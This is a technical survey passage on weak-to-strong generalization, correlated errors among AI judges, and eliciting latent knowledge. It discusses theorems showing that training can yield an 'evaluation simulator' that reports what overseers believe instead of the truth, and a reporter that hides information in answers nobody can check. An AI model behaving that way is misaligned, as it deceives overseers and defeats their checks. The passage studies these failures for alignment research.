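*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for images with several noisy tags. Suppose, for example, that the tags "blue" and "dolphin" are independent once we know whether the sea is really in the picture. Then these two tags and the noisy tag "sea" together determine how often "sea" is wrong. Without this independence, the three tags are not enough to determine it.

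### Whether anyone can test for independence

With three judges and yes/no answers, the assumption of independence usually cannot be tested. Three judges can give eight combinations of answers, and because the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 1, any seven of them determine the eighth. The model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of true "yes" answers. It can therefore fit the data exactly even when it is wrong. Hanada and Futami note the same problem with their two-group version. An impossible accuracy would again rule out independence, but all the figures in the example above are possible.

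A fourth judge makes it possible to test whether the errors are independent, because there are now fifteen independent numbers and only nine unknowns. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) splits four judges into two pairs and multiplies the covariance of one pair by that of the other. The three possible splits give the same product if all errors are independent.

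Suppose we add a second truth-tracking student to the example, also right 90% of the time and with independent errors. Pairing the supervisor with its imitator, and the two truth-tracking students with each other, gives 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576. The other two ways of pairing the judges each give 0.32 × 0.288, or about 0.092. These products differ, so the four judges' errors can't all be independent. But the check doesn't show which pair shares errors. Every answer is consistent with the supervisor and its imitator sharing errors, but also with the supervisor always being right and the two truth-tracking students sharing the errors that make them disagree with it.

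Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues model such groups as each having a hidden "teacher", whose answers the judges in the group repeat with some noise. They applied the method to a public competition on detecting mutations in DNA, with more than 100 classifiers. From the predictions alone, the method found strong dependencies like those visible once the organisers had released the correct answers. However, the model assumes that the teachers' errors are independent given the truth, which is the original assumption applied to groups instead of individual judges. With three or more groups, one can treat each group as a judge and proceed as before, but the example has only two groups, which leaves the same problem as having two judges.

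The check passes even when all the students learned from one supervisor. For example, if four students copy the supervisor's answers but randomly flip 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of them, they behave exactly like independent judges of the supervisor's answer, and the formula gives them accuracies of 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, their real accuracies are 68%, 66%, 64% and 62%. This is a serious problem for label-free selection because the candidates have often all trained on the same weak labels.

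In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version for judges that give scores. If an error common to all the judges can vary freely from one response to the next, it cannot be detected from their scores alone, because it moves the average score without causing any disagreement. They also cite work that separates quality from shared bias under assumptions about the structure of the bias.

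Some shared errors can be detected without the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two models a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", such contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. The remainder included cases in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Without knowing which claim is true, an observer can't distinguish these cases from ones in which both models are right.

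### How far language models share errors

The independence assumption would still be useful if it were roughly true of real models. Recent measurements suggest that it usually isn't. A common summary is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues ran five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, which made ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a panel of nine at 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

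Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. One pair from different companies agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

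A natural remedy is to choose judges from different developers, but the benefit seems small. Gorbett and colleagues explain why with a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Lowering the correlation only affects the second term. The researchers tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families, but the rate of shared errors was slightly higher. On a dataset of film reviews, Dawid and Skene's model underestimated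 the rate of shared errors for most pairs.

More capable models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. After adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, it found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern even after accounting for developer and model size. Hossain and colleagues more recently tested three leading models on another dataset of chatbot replies. Each model was right on 91–93% of items, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

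The cause is unclear. One possibility is that some items are hard for every model, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the weaker models, the correlation among leading models on that dataset hardly changed.

The most encouraging result, from the same study, is that the errors of leading models and much weaker ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This suggests that a weak supervisor and a strong model may begin with fairly independent errors, although training the strong model on the supervisor's labels could remove much of that independence. More independence also does not guarantee better decisions. The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, while three of the leading models reached 93.3% without help.

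For ranking students, the direction of a judge's bias matters as well as its size. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The resulting scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones, because a student gets credit for repeating the judge's mistakes and loses credit for correcting them.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of items with trusted answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and the errors the judges share. This method needs some labels, and it relies on the judges sharing errors in much the same way on items that nobody can check.

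## Students that agree wherever their answers can be checked

Two students have a hidden disagreement when they differ only on items that nobody can check, so trusted answers cannot show which student is right. Christiano and colleagues approach this case through a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to get a model to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check.

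Their example is an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. It may eventually find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. People would see nothing wrong in the predicted footage, and the actions are too complicated for them to follow. But the predictor could hardly predict the false picture without representing the tampering in some form, so it contains the information people need.

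To get it out, one could train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder cases. At least two reporters would fit such training perfectly:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own account of events into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator looks through those records for the diamond.
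- The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The Alignment Research Center compares the translator and the simulator on two cases with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the translator answers "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, while the simulator answers "yes" in both. Nobody could label the second case correctly from the footage, so the training data contain no cases like it, and both reporters have the same training loss.

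Better-informed labellers would help up to a point. Suppose there are a hundred ways to hack the camera, and a trusted person uses one of them and then labels the footage with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an observer who thought of only three other ways would miss the tampering, but a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred would get it right. It would fail only when an attack relied on physics that people don't understand. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that such teaching can produce. Each improvement rules out only some simulators. Christiano and colleagues conclude that finding the translator seems to require information beyond the reporter's behaviour.

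### The evaluator as part of the environment

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into theorems. They describe the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and the student's answer is one of these variables. A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent for anyone who doesn't. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in September 1846. In ELK, "latent" means latent for whoever is asking the questions, whether or not the student can observe the variable.

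In their example, an engineer and a student each label a code snippet as correct or incorrect, and the student gets a reward of 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The engineer is the evaluator, though an automated check could also be one. Correctness is observable in training, where the engineer can tell whether a snippet is correct, but latent for the subtly flawed snippets that come later, where the engineer can't. The reward depends on the engineer's label in both settings, because nobody can compute a reward from something they can't observe.

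An evaluation simulator is a student that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. It is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

A student is capable on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest expected reward in all of them. A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial student and the data into a finished student. A training strategy is indifferent between two students if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one.

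Lemma 1 concerns any two goals that have the same best answers throughout training. In some situations outside training, the best answers under the second goal are very bad under the first. If a strategy may produce any student that is capable in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal outside training. The proof uses a student that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. Its training answers are also the best under the first goal, so it counts as capable in training, and the strategy may produce it.

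Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to the goals of giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator. If the evaluator never errs in training but errs in some other situation, the two goals lead to the same answers in training but different answers in that situation. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest student, even though all its feedback was correct.

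### Mistakes that a student can learn

Theorem 5.1 reaches a stronger conclusion for evaluators that err in training. If the errors are learnable, every capable student is the evaluation simulator. An error is learnable if, given what the student can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Training rewards the student for matching the verdict, so an honest answer on such an item gets less reward than a dishonest one, and an honest student can't be capable.

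Suppose a training set has 10,000 snippets, of which 200 contain a certain kind of timing bug. The engineer wrongly passes 180 of these 200 and judges every other snippet correctly. A student that flags all 200 is right about every snippet but matches only 9,820 of the engineer's verdicts, while one that passes all 200 misses every bug but matches 9,980. Training that rewards matching the engineer's verdicts therefore selects the second student.

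If the engineer passes only 80 of the 200, the most probable verdict on such a snippet is "incorrect", which is true. The engineer's mistakes are then not a learnable error in the theorem's sense, and a student earns the most reward by flagging all 200. This is why unpredictable errors do less harm than learnable ones. But the threshold applies only when training rewards single answers. Many training methods instead score the probability that a student assigns to each answer, and they would reward it for predicting that the engineer misses 40% of these bugs. The student's most probable answer would still be right, but it would have learned something about the engineer that could cause it to make mistakes on other code. Christiano and colleagues accordingly treat any systematic error as an advantage for the simulator.

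Training can reward imitation even when every label is correct. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a student trained to reproduce human answers has to choose the wording a person would use. The discussion in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* suggests that this takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. The proposed remedy, which Christiano and colleagues also propose, is to penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. The student would then not be penalised for giving a correct answer in unusual words.

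One step in the proof of Theorem 5.1 requires more than capability in training. To call the student dishonest, Friedl and colleagues have to show that it believes something other than what it says. They rely on Richens and Everitt's earlier proof that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have an accurate model of it. A student that is capable only on the training data might miss the same bug the engineer misses, in which case passing the buggy code is an honest mistake. The code has the bug either way, so this matters more for judging the student's honesty than for deciding whether to rely on its answers.

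### How far the premises hold

Whether a training strategy counts as indifferent depends on what its developers know. No real training run is literally indifferent, since a given starting model, dataset and random seed lead to one particular student. But even a strategy that would produce the translator every time counts as indifferent if its developers can't rule out the simulator. So Theorem 5.2 doesn't rule out a solution in which someone shows that training favours translators. Christiano and colleagues look for such a solution in penalties on complex or slow reporters, but describe cases in which the simulator would be simpler or faster than the translator.

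Friedl and colleagues claim more in their abstract than the theorem proves. They write that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy that scores only behaviour may still favour one kind of student because of the student's architecture or starting weights. If developers knew that the strategy always favoured the translator, it would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply.

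If the labels are perfect, any reliable preference for the translator is enough to select it, because the two candidates are otherwise tied. If the labels contain learnable errors, the preference must outweigh the reward for copying them, which in the timing-bug example is 160 labels in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. With a billion examples, it might have to be around one in a billion. They think this may be achievable if people leave a case unlabelled whenever an AI critic gives them reason to doubt the label, and recheck the few examples that most influence the student's answers to hard questions.

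The theorem shows only that a strategy may produce the simulator, not how often it does. Developers can't measure the frequency by training many students and counting the simulators, because they have no test that identifies simulators. If twenty students trained with different seeds gave the same answers on difficult code, they could all be translators or all be simulators.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the student and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so every question refers to something in the student's model. Christiano and colleagues call the failure of this assumption ontology mismatch. A predictor that reasons about atoms might have no variable for "diamond", although someone could define one in terms of atoms. A predictor with less familiar concepts might have nothing that clearly corresponds to a diamond. Dropping the assumption would make the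 developers' problem worse, because the translator would become harder to build and perhaps even to define, while the simulator would still only have to predict what people will say. The impossibility result is more worrying because it holds even when the variables are shared, which is the easier case.

### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

A student's behaviour in training gives some information about what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer about behaviour elsewhere when an agent always takes the decision that is best according to its model of the world. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in training, and that the observer sees the decisions, their circumstances and their outcomes.

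Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common groups, which nobody can observe, and two of the groups share a certain blood pressure level. Two models of how the treatments work reproduce everything in the training record. Now suppose that a second drug gives all patients that blood pressure. The two models imply the following success rates:

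| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI guided by the first model would choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, and one guided by the second model would choose treatment 0. The training record doesn't show which model the AI has learned.

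The record does narrow the range. It implies that the AI expects treatment 1 to do between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than treatment 0. Without the record, the difference could be up to 100 points in either direction. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. This AI is neither, because the observer can't rule out either treatment.

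Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention sets some variables to known values, as the drug does here. Ruling out a decision tends to be easier if those values were common in training, or if the AI was trained in several environments. By Theorem 3, if the AI knows that something about a variable will change but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training record contains.

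These calculations assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Students that learned to judge code and students that learned to predict an engineer have different goals, and the training record doesn't show which goal a student has. Bellot and colleagues find that behaviour gives no information about decisions in new settings if nothing links the agent's real goal to the one the observer measures. A partial link helps a little. If a patient who recovers by the measured standard has at least a 90% chance of also counting as recovered by the AI's own standard, the range for the medical AI runs from 64 points worse to 82 points better. The corresponding assumption for code would be that the engineer's verdict usually matches the truth, which is hardest to justify for the subtle flaws that make the choice of student important.

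### From training to selection

The theorems are about how developers produce a student, but much the same argument applies to choosing between two finished students. If a translator and a simulator give the same answers to every checkable item, any score computed from those answers is the same for both. A rule that uses only such scores therefore does no better in the worst case than a coin toss.

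It is also easier to show that a selection rule is indifferent between the students than to show that a training algorithm is. Training may favor one kind of student without the developers knowing, but a rule based only on the students' answers can't favor either kind when those answers are identical. Any preference has to be based on something else about the students.

Examining the reporter alone would not be enough. Suppose two predictors, A and B, predict the same footage, and each has internal variables p and q. In A, p records whether the diamond is in the room, and q records whether a person watching the footage would think so. In B, the roles are reversed. One reporter reads p and another reads q. The two variables agree in every checkable case, so both reporters answer those cases correctly with either predictor. But the translator for A is the reporter that reads p, and the translator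 for B is the one that reads q. A rule based only on a reporter's length, speed and answers to checkable questions will choose the same reporter for both predictors, so it will be wrong for one of them.

So a rule that reliably finds the translator must depend on the particular predictor. The same is true for a finetuned language model, where the meaning of the last layers' input depends on the layers below. Methods that read a student's activations are attempts to use this information.

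A translator must depend on its particular predictor, but a simulator can be made to depend on it too. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it should work with almost any predictor, while a translator would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the predictor's variables. Their counterexample is a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the predictor it was trained with, and gives nonsensical answers if not. It works with only that predictor, as a translator does, but still reports what a person would believe.

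The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals when it offered prizes for solutions to ELK, and several relied on some other sign that a reporter is a translator. One proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers help a second AI with a task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. A translator's answers should help because they describe what is really happening. But a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and the second AI could learn to decode these answers even if they were false.

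Another proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in a student's answers. In a series of thefts, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up too quickly to appear in any frame. The simulator reports every theft until that point and then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe, whereas the translator reports them all. But it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting a single "not" barely changes its internal state but may correspond to a large change in the world, so its translator would also change its answers abruptly.

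Someone choosing between finished students can also compare their answers with the engineer's verdicts on code that nobody can check, even though some of those verdicts will be wrong. If one student were certainly a translator and the other certainly a simulator of this engineer, the one that disagreed with the engineer would be the better choice. Real candidates come with no such guarantee, because a student might simulate a more careful engineer. That student would also disagree with the real engineer, but it would still approve any code whose flaws are beyond human understanding.

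## Disagreement with the supervisor as evidence of learning the truth

A student may disagree with its supervisor because it can't copy the supervisor's mistakes. If the correct labels follow a pattern the student already knows from pretraining, and the wrong ones follow no pattern it can pick up, the student will learn to give the correct answers. Most of its disagreements will then be corrections, so it will beat the supervisor on yes/no questions. Checking whether they are corrections requires an answer key, but if mistakes are generally harder for students to copy than correct answers, the amount of disagreement might indicate how much a student has learned.

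### What the first students copied

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. After ordinary finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student has copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially on items that the supervisors got wrong. This is surprising because larger students have more capacity to imitate, and the researchers did not stop their training early. They suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least when finetuning data are limited. The result is good evidence that errors can be harder to copy than correct answers, but the researchers needed an answer key to establish it. Without one, a researcher could see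 that agreement fell, but not whether it fell mostly on the supervisor's errors.

### Copying increases with training

A student that fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor's answers and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues' students saw limited data, but when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training set. The student could not have been memorising repeated examples, so it was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new items.

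To measure how much is lost by choosing when to stop training without the correct answers, the researchers used those answers to find the best stopping point. On language tasks, stopping there gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end and about 10 points higher than stopping by held-out weak labels. Stopping by the weak labels therefore seems to have captured only about a third of the available gain. On chat preferences, the best stopping point beat training to the end by about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

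*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple model with the same rise and fall. Each network has a random, fixed first layer, and training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and fits the truth as well as those neurons allow. The student has unlimited neurons, starts by predicting zero, and gradually learns the supervisor's predictions. As it trains, the error from what it has not yet learned shrinks. Another part of its error comes from quirks in the supervisor's predictions caused by the supervisor's random first layer, and this part grows as the student copies them. If training never stops, the student's predictions eventually match the supervisor's exactly.

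The misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions, falls throughout this process. It is largest when the student has learned nothing and zero when the student's predictions match the supervisor's exactly. If the student can beat its supervisor, it does so in between, so neither the largest nor the smallest misfit identifies the best moment to stop.

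Oliveira and Paquette prove that the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where predicting zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. For some targets, stopping training early gets within a constant factor of this limit. But the right stopping time depends on how complex the true function is, so knowing the mathematics of training isn't enough to identify it. If the function has both simple and complex parts, these can require incompatible stopping times.

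Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training labels too closely, would be a more convenient safeguard if it worked reliably. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in a form of linear regression, a student can outperform a supervisor that was regularised too little. It also shows that a student can outperform its supervisor if the student's regularisation suits the true function better, but an overseer would have to know or assume that it does. Burns and colleagues tried several standard kinds of regularisation on language models and found no significant improvement.

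### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested directly whether the type of error matters. They took the internal features that a mid-sized language model computes for science questions, and trained simple linear classifiers on them. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. They then compared three kinds of weak labels:

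- With the supervisor's own answers, the student improved very little, and its agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy.
- With correct answers flipped at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With the answers of a 300-feature supervisor plus random flips, the student became about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

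In the third case, the student has only removed the noise from its labels and recovered the supervisor's underlying answers, including the systematic errors. It disagrees with many of the labels and is more accurate than they are, which can be mistaken for evidence that it has learned the truth. For example, a student trained on a tired engineer's labels might learn the answers the engineer would give when rested.

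Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels with equal error rates on ordinary language tasks. In some sets the errors fell on the longest or shortest items, and in others on the items about which a strong model trained on correct answers was most or least confident. The students' results varied widely. They learned the errors on long items much faster than a small model's natural errors, and when the errors were random, their accuracy often improved throughout training.

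Li and Cai give a theoretical example of the same effect. Their supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the resulting student has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

Whether a student copies an error also depends on how often it made that error before training. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student generates its own answers and a teacher model scores them. The teachers sometimes made a particular mistake, such as ending a list too early. Students that already made the mistake in at least 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 training steps, while those that started at 0.05% or less did not. For another student model, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

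This supports the idea that strong students resist errors they would almost never make themselves. But a student can pick up an error along with something useful. One student never ended lists too early but often continued past the end. Training with the faulty teacher corrected this but also taught the student to end lists too early. A teacher without the fault corrected the original problem without introducing the new one.

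A shortage of weak labels can also prevent copying. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), student and supervisor are linear models of the same kind, and the student trains to convergence. With a limited number of labelled examples, the student can't reproduce its supervisor exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* also finds that a student can beat its supervisor without early stopping when the training set is limited. But a shortage of labels can also prevent a student from learning what the supervisor gets right, so the resulting disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the student has corrected the supervisor's mistakes.

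Collecting more weak labels does not correct for systematic errors in them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its framework, that a student trained on such labels does not converge to the true function as the amount of data grows.

### When copying an error has a cost

Students might fail to copy an error because copying it would force them to get similar items wrong, including some that the supervisor labelled correctly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this idea to bound the student's error. The paper defines a neighbourhood for each item, such as all its fluent paraphrases, and calls a student robust on an item if the student gives the same answer to all the item's neighbours.

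Their main assumption, called expansion, applies separately to each set of items with the same true answer. If a student is both right and robust on a share p of the items that the supervisor labelled correctly, the neighbours of those items must include more than a share c × p of the items that the supervisor mislabelled. The constant c measures how closely the correctly labelled and mislabelled items are connected. The condition must hold for every student that training could produce, except those for which p is very small.

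Suppose c is 0.8 and the supervisor labels 70 out of 100 such items correctly. A fully robust student that is right on 95% of those 70 must also be right on more than 76% of the other 30, because that many are neighbours of items it gets right. Its overall accuracy is therefore at least 89%, compared with the supervisor's 70%. To copy more of the supervisor's errors, the student would have to disagree with more of the correct labels.

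For a fully robust student whose disagreement with the supervisor is not too large, Lang and colleagues' theorem simplifies to:

student error ≤ disagreement + supervisor error × (1 − 3c/2)

In this formula, among equally robust students, the one that disagrees least with the weak labels has the strongest guarantee. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a student that fits the weak labels while staying as robust as possible.

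They tested the theory on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and chose the sentiment of the more frequent one. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The student figures below are the worst of five training runs, and the bound comes from a tighter version of the theorem.

| True sentiment | Measured c | Supervisor error | Disagreement | Bound on student error | Student error |
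|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student disagreed with its supervisor more than twice as often on positive reviews as on negative ones, but it was more accurate than the supervisor only on negative reviews. The disagreement and error rates imply that the student was right in about four-fifths of the disagreements over negative reviews and slightly less than half of those over positive reviews. These fractions are approximate because the highest disagreement rate and the highest error rate may come from different runs.

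The bound correctly indicated where the student would improve, but calculating it required correct answers. To estimate c, the researchers had to know which reviews the rule had mislabelled. For each of these, GPT-4 then wrote a related paraphrase containing the word that would have produced the right label. This assumes that the paraphrases kept the original sentiment. Finding the worst case over all possible students is infeasible, so the researchers trained students on many random samples and took the lowest value of c, which could miss a worse case.

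Lang and colleagues present this as a test of whether the condition holds on real data, not as a way to choose students. Anyone with enough correct answers to run the test could use them to score the students directly. Someone could instead estimate c on a task with known answers and reuse it on another task, but they would have to assume that the two tasks have similar structure.

Expansion can also fail, for example when a supervisor is wrong about all long texts, because most paraphrases of a long text are also long and so also mislabelled. Then c is close to 0, and the theorem only bounds the student's error by the disagreement plus the supervisor's error. Subtle flaws in code could cause the same problem if an engineer who misses a flaw in one program also misses it in every rewritten version.

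### Misfit as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result in which disagreement counts in the student's favour. It applies to tasks with numerical answers and scores models by mean squared error. Let w be the supervisor's predictions, s the student's predictions and g the truth, and write ‖a − b‖² for the mean squared difference between a and b. The misfit is then ‖w − s‖². The result requires three conditions:

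1. The set of possible students is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two students in the set is also in the set.
2. The trained student s is the member of the set that best fits the weak labels.
3. The truth g is also in the set.

The first condition holds, for example, if training adjusts only a final linear layer. To derive the bound, split the supervisor's error into three terms, where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of a and b:

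‖w − g‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨w − s, s − g⟩

The last term cannot be negative. To see why, move the student a small fraction t of the way from s to g. Because the set is convex and contains both, the new student is also in the set. Its misfit is:

‖w − s‖² + 2t⟨w − s, s − g⟩ + t²‖s − g‖²

Since s is already the best fit, this cannot be less than ‖w − s‖². But when t is very small, the t² term is negligible, so a negative value of ⟨w − s, s − g⟩ would make the new misfit smaller. The average product must therefore be zero or positive, and dropping it from the first equation gives:

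student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. Measuring the supervisor's error requires ground truth, but the misfit can be computed from the two models' predictions alone. So if the three conditions hold, one can be sure that the student's error is at least 0.12 lower than the supervisor's without knowing the supervisor's error.

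The third condition matters most. If the set of students contains the truth, anything in the supervisor's predictions that no student can represent must be error, and leaving it out can only help. In Charikar and colleagues' simulations and tests on molecular data, the improvement closely matched the misfit, even when they added a nonlinear step that made the set non-convex.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the truth is outside the set. Let m be the misfit and F the lowest error that any student in the set could achieve. For a linear student, a result by Li and Cai implies that the improvement can be anywhere from m − 2√(mF) to m + 2√(mF). With a misfit of 0.12 and an F of 0.01, this range is 0.05 to 0.19. If F is 0.03 or more, the same misfit no longer guarantees any improvement. Estimating F would normally require correct answers.

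Li and Cai describe two worlds with identical labels. The student is worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other, but the misfit is 1 in both.

Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse. The misfit then matched the student's *loss* of accuracy relative to its supervisor. The same thing happened in the original arrangement when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the supposedly stronger eight-layer network had learned worse features than the two-layer one. A large misfit therefore counts in a student's favour only if we have independent reason to think that the student has better features than its supervisor. That is often a reasonable assumption for a modern language model supervised by a much smaller one, though it is less safe on unfamiliar tasks.

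*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification scored by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The training method reverses the usual roles of the student's and supervisor's predictions in the measure of misfit. It also averages many classifiers, such as 100, to make up for the student's set of possible classifiers not being convex. The student must still be able to represent the truth. Lower cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a student can achieve it by becoming less confident in its mistakes.

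### Why the largest misfit is a poor choice

Charikar and colleagues suggest using their bound to choose among students trained by different supervisors. They subtract each student's misfit from its supervisor's true error and pick the student with the smallest result. This method picked the best of eight students on two of their three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.0, while the best student's was 3.8.

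The rule requires the supervisors' true errors, so it needs ground-truth labels. But if all the candidates share a supervisor, its error is the same for each of them, and the rule reduces to choosing the student with the largest misfit, which seems to need no ground truth.

Picking the student with the largest misfit doesn't work, because the theorem covers only the best fit in each set. If the student with a misfit of 0.12 has an error of exactly 0.18, adding random noise with a variance of 0.05 to its predictions raises its misfit to 0.17 and its error to 0.23, but the formula would put the error at no more than 0.13. Within a single convex set, the theorem covers the student with the *smallest* misfit, so picking the largest would always reject that student.

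Comparing only the best fits from different sets is not safe either. A smaller set leaves a larger misfit, which is good if the set still contains the truth but often bad if it doesn't. As an extreme case, suppose each student in the set gives the same answer to every item. Suppose also that the true values have a variance of 1, and that the supervisor has an error of 0.30, from mistakes that average zero and are unrelated to the true values. The best of these students has a misfit of 1.30 and an error of 1, but the formula would put its error at −1 or less, which is impossible.

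Impossible values also appeared in Charikar and colleagues' real data. For one student, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39. An impossible value shows that the conditions do not hold, but the conditions can also fail when the value is plausible.

When the candidates have different supervisors, a large misfit may just mean that the supervisor was bad. For linear students that can represent the truth, the improvement equals the misfit exactly. A supervisor with an error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.12 therefore produces a student with an error of 0.18. Another with an error of 1.00 and a misfit of 0.50 produces a much worse student, with an error of 0.50, despite the larger improvement. Li and Cai prove that choosing supervisors to maximise improvement can be arbitrarily worse than choosing them to minimise the student's error.

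### Differences that exist before training

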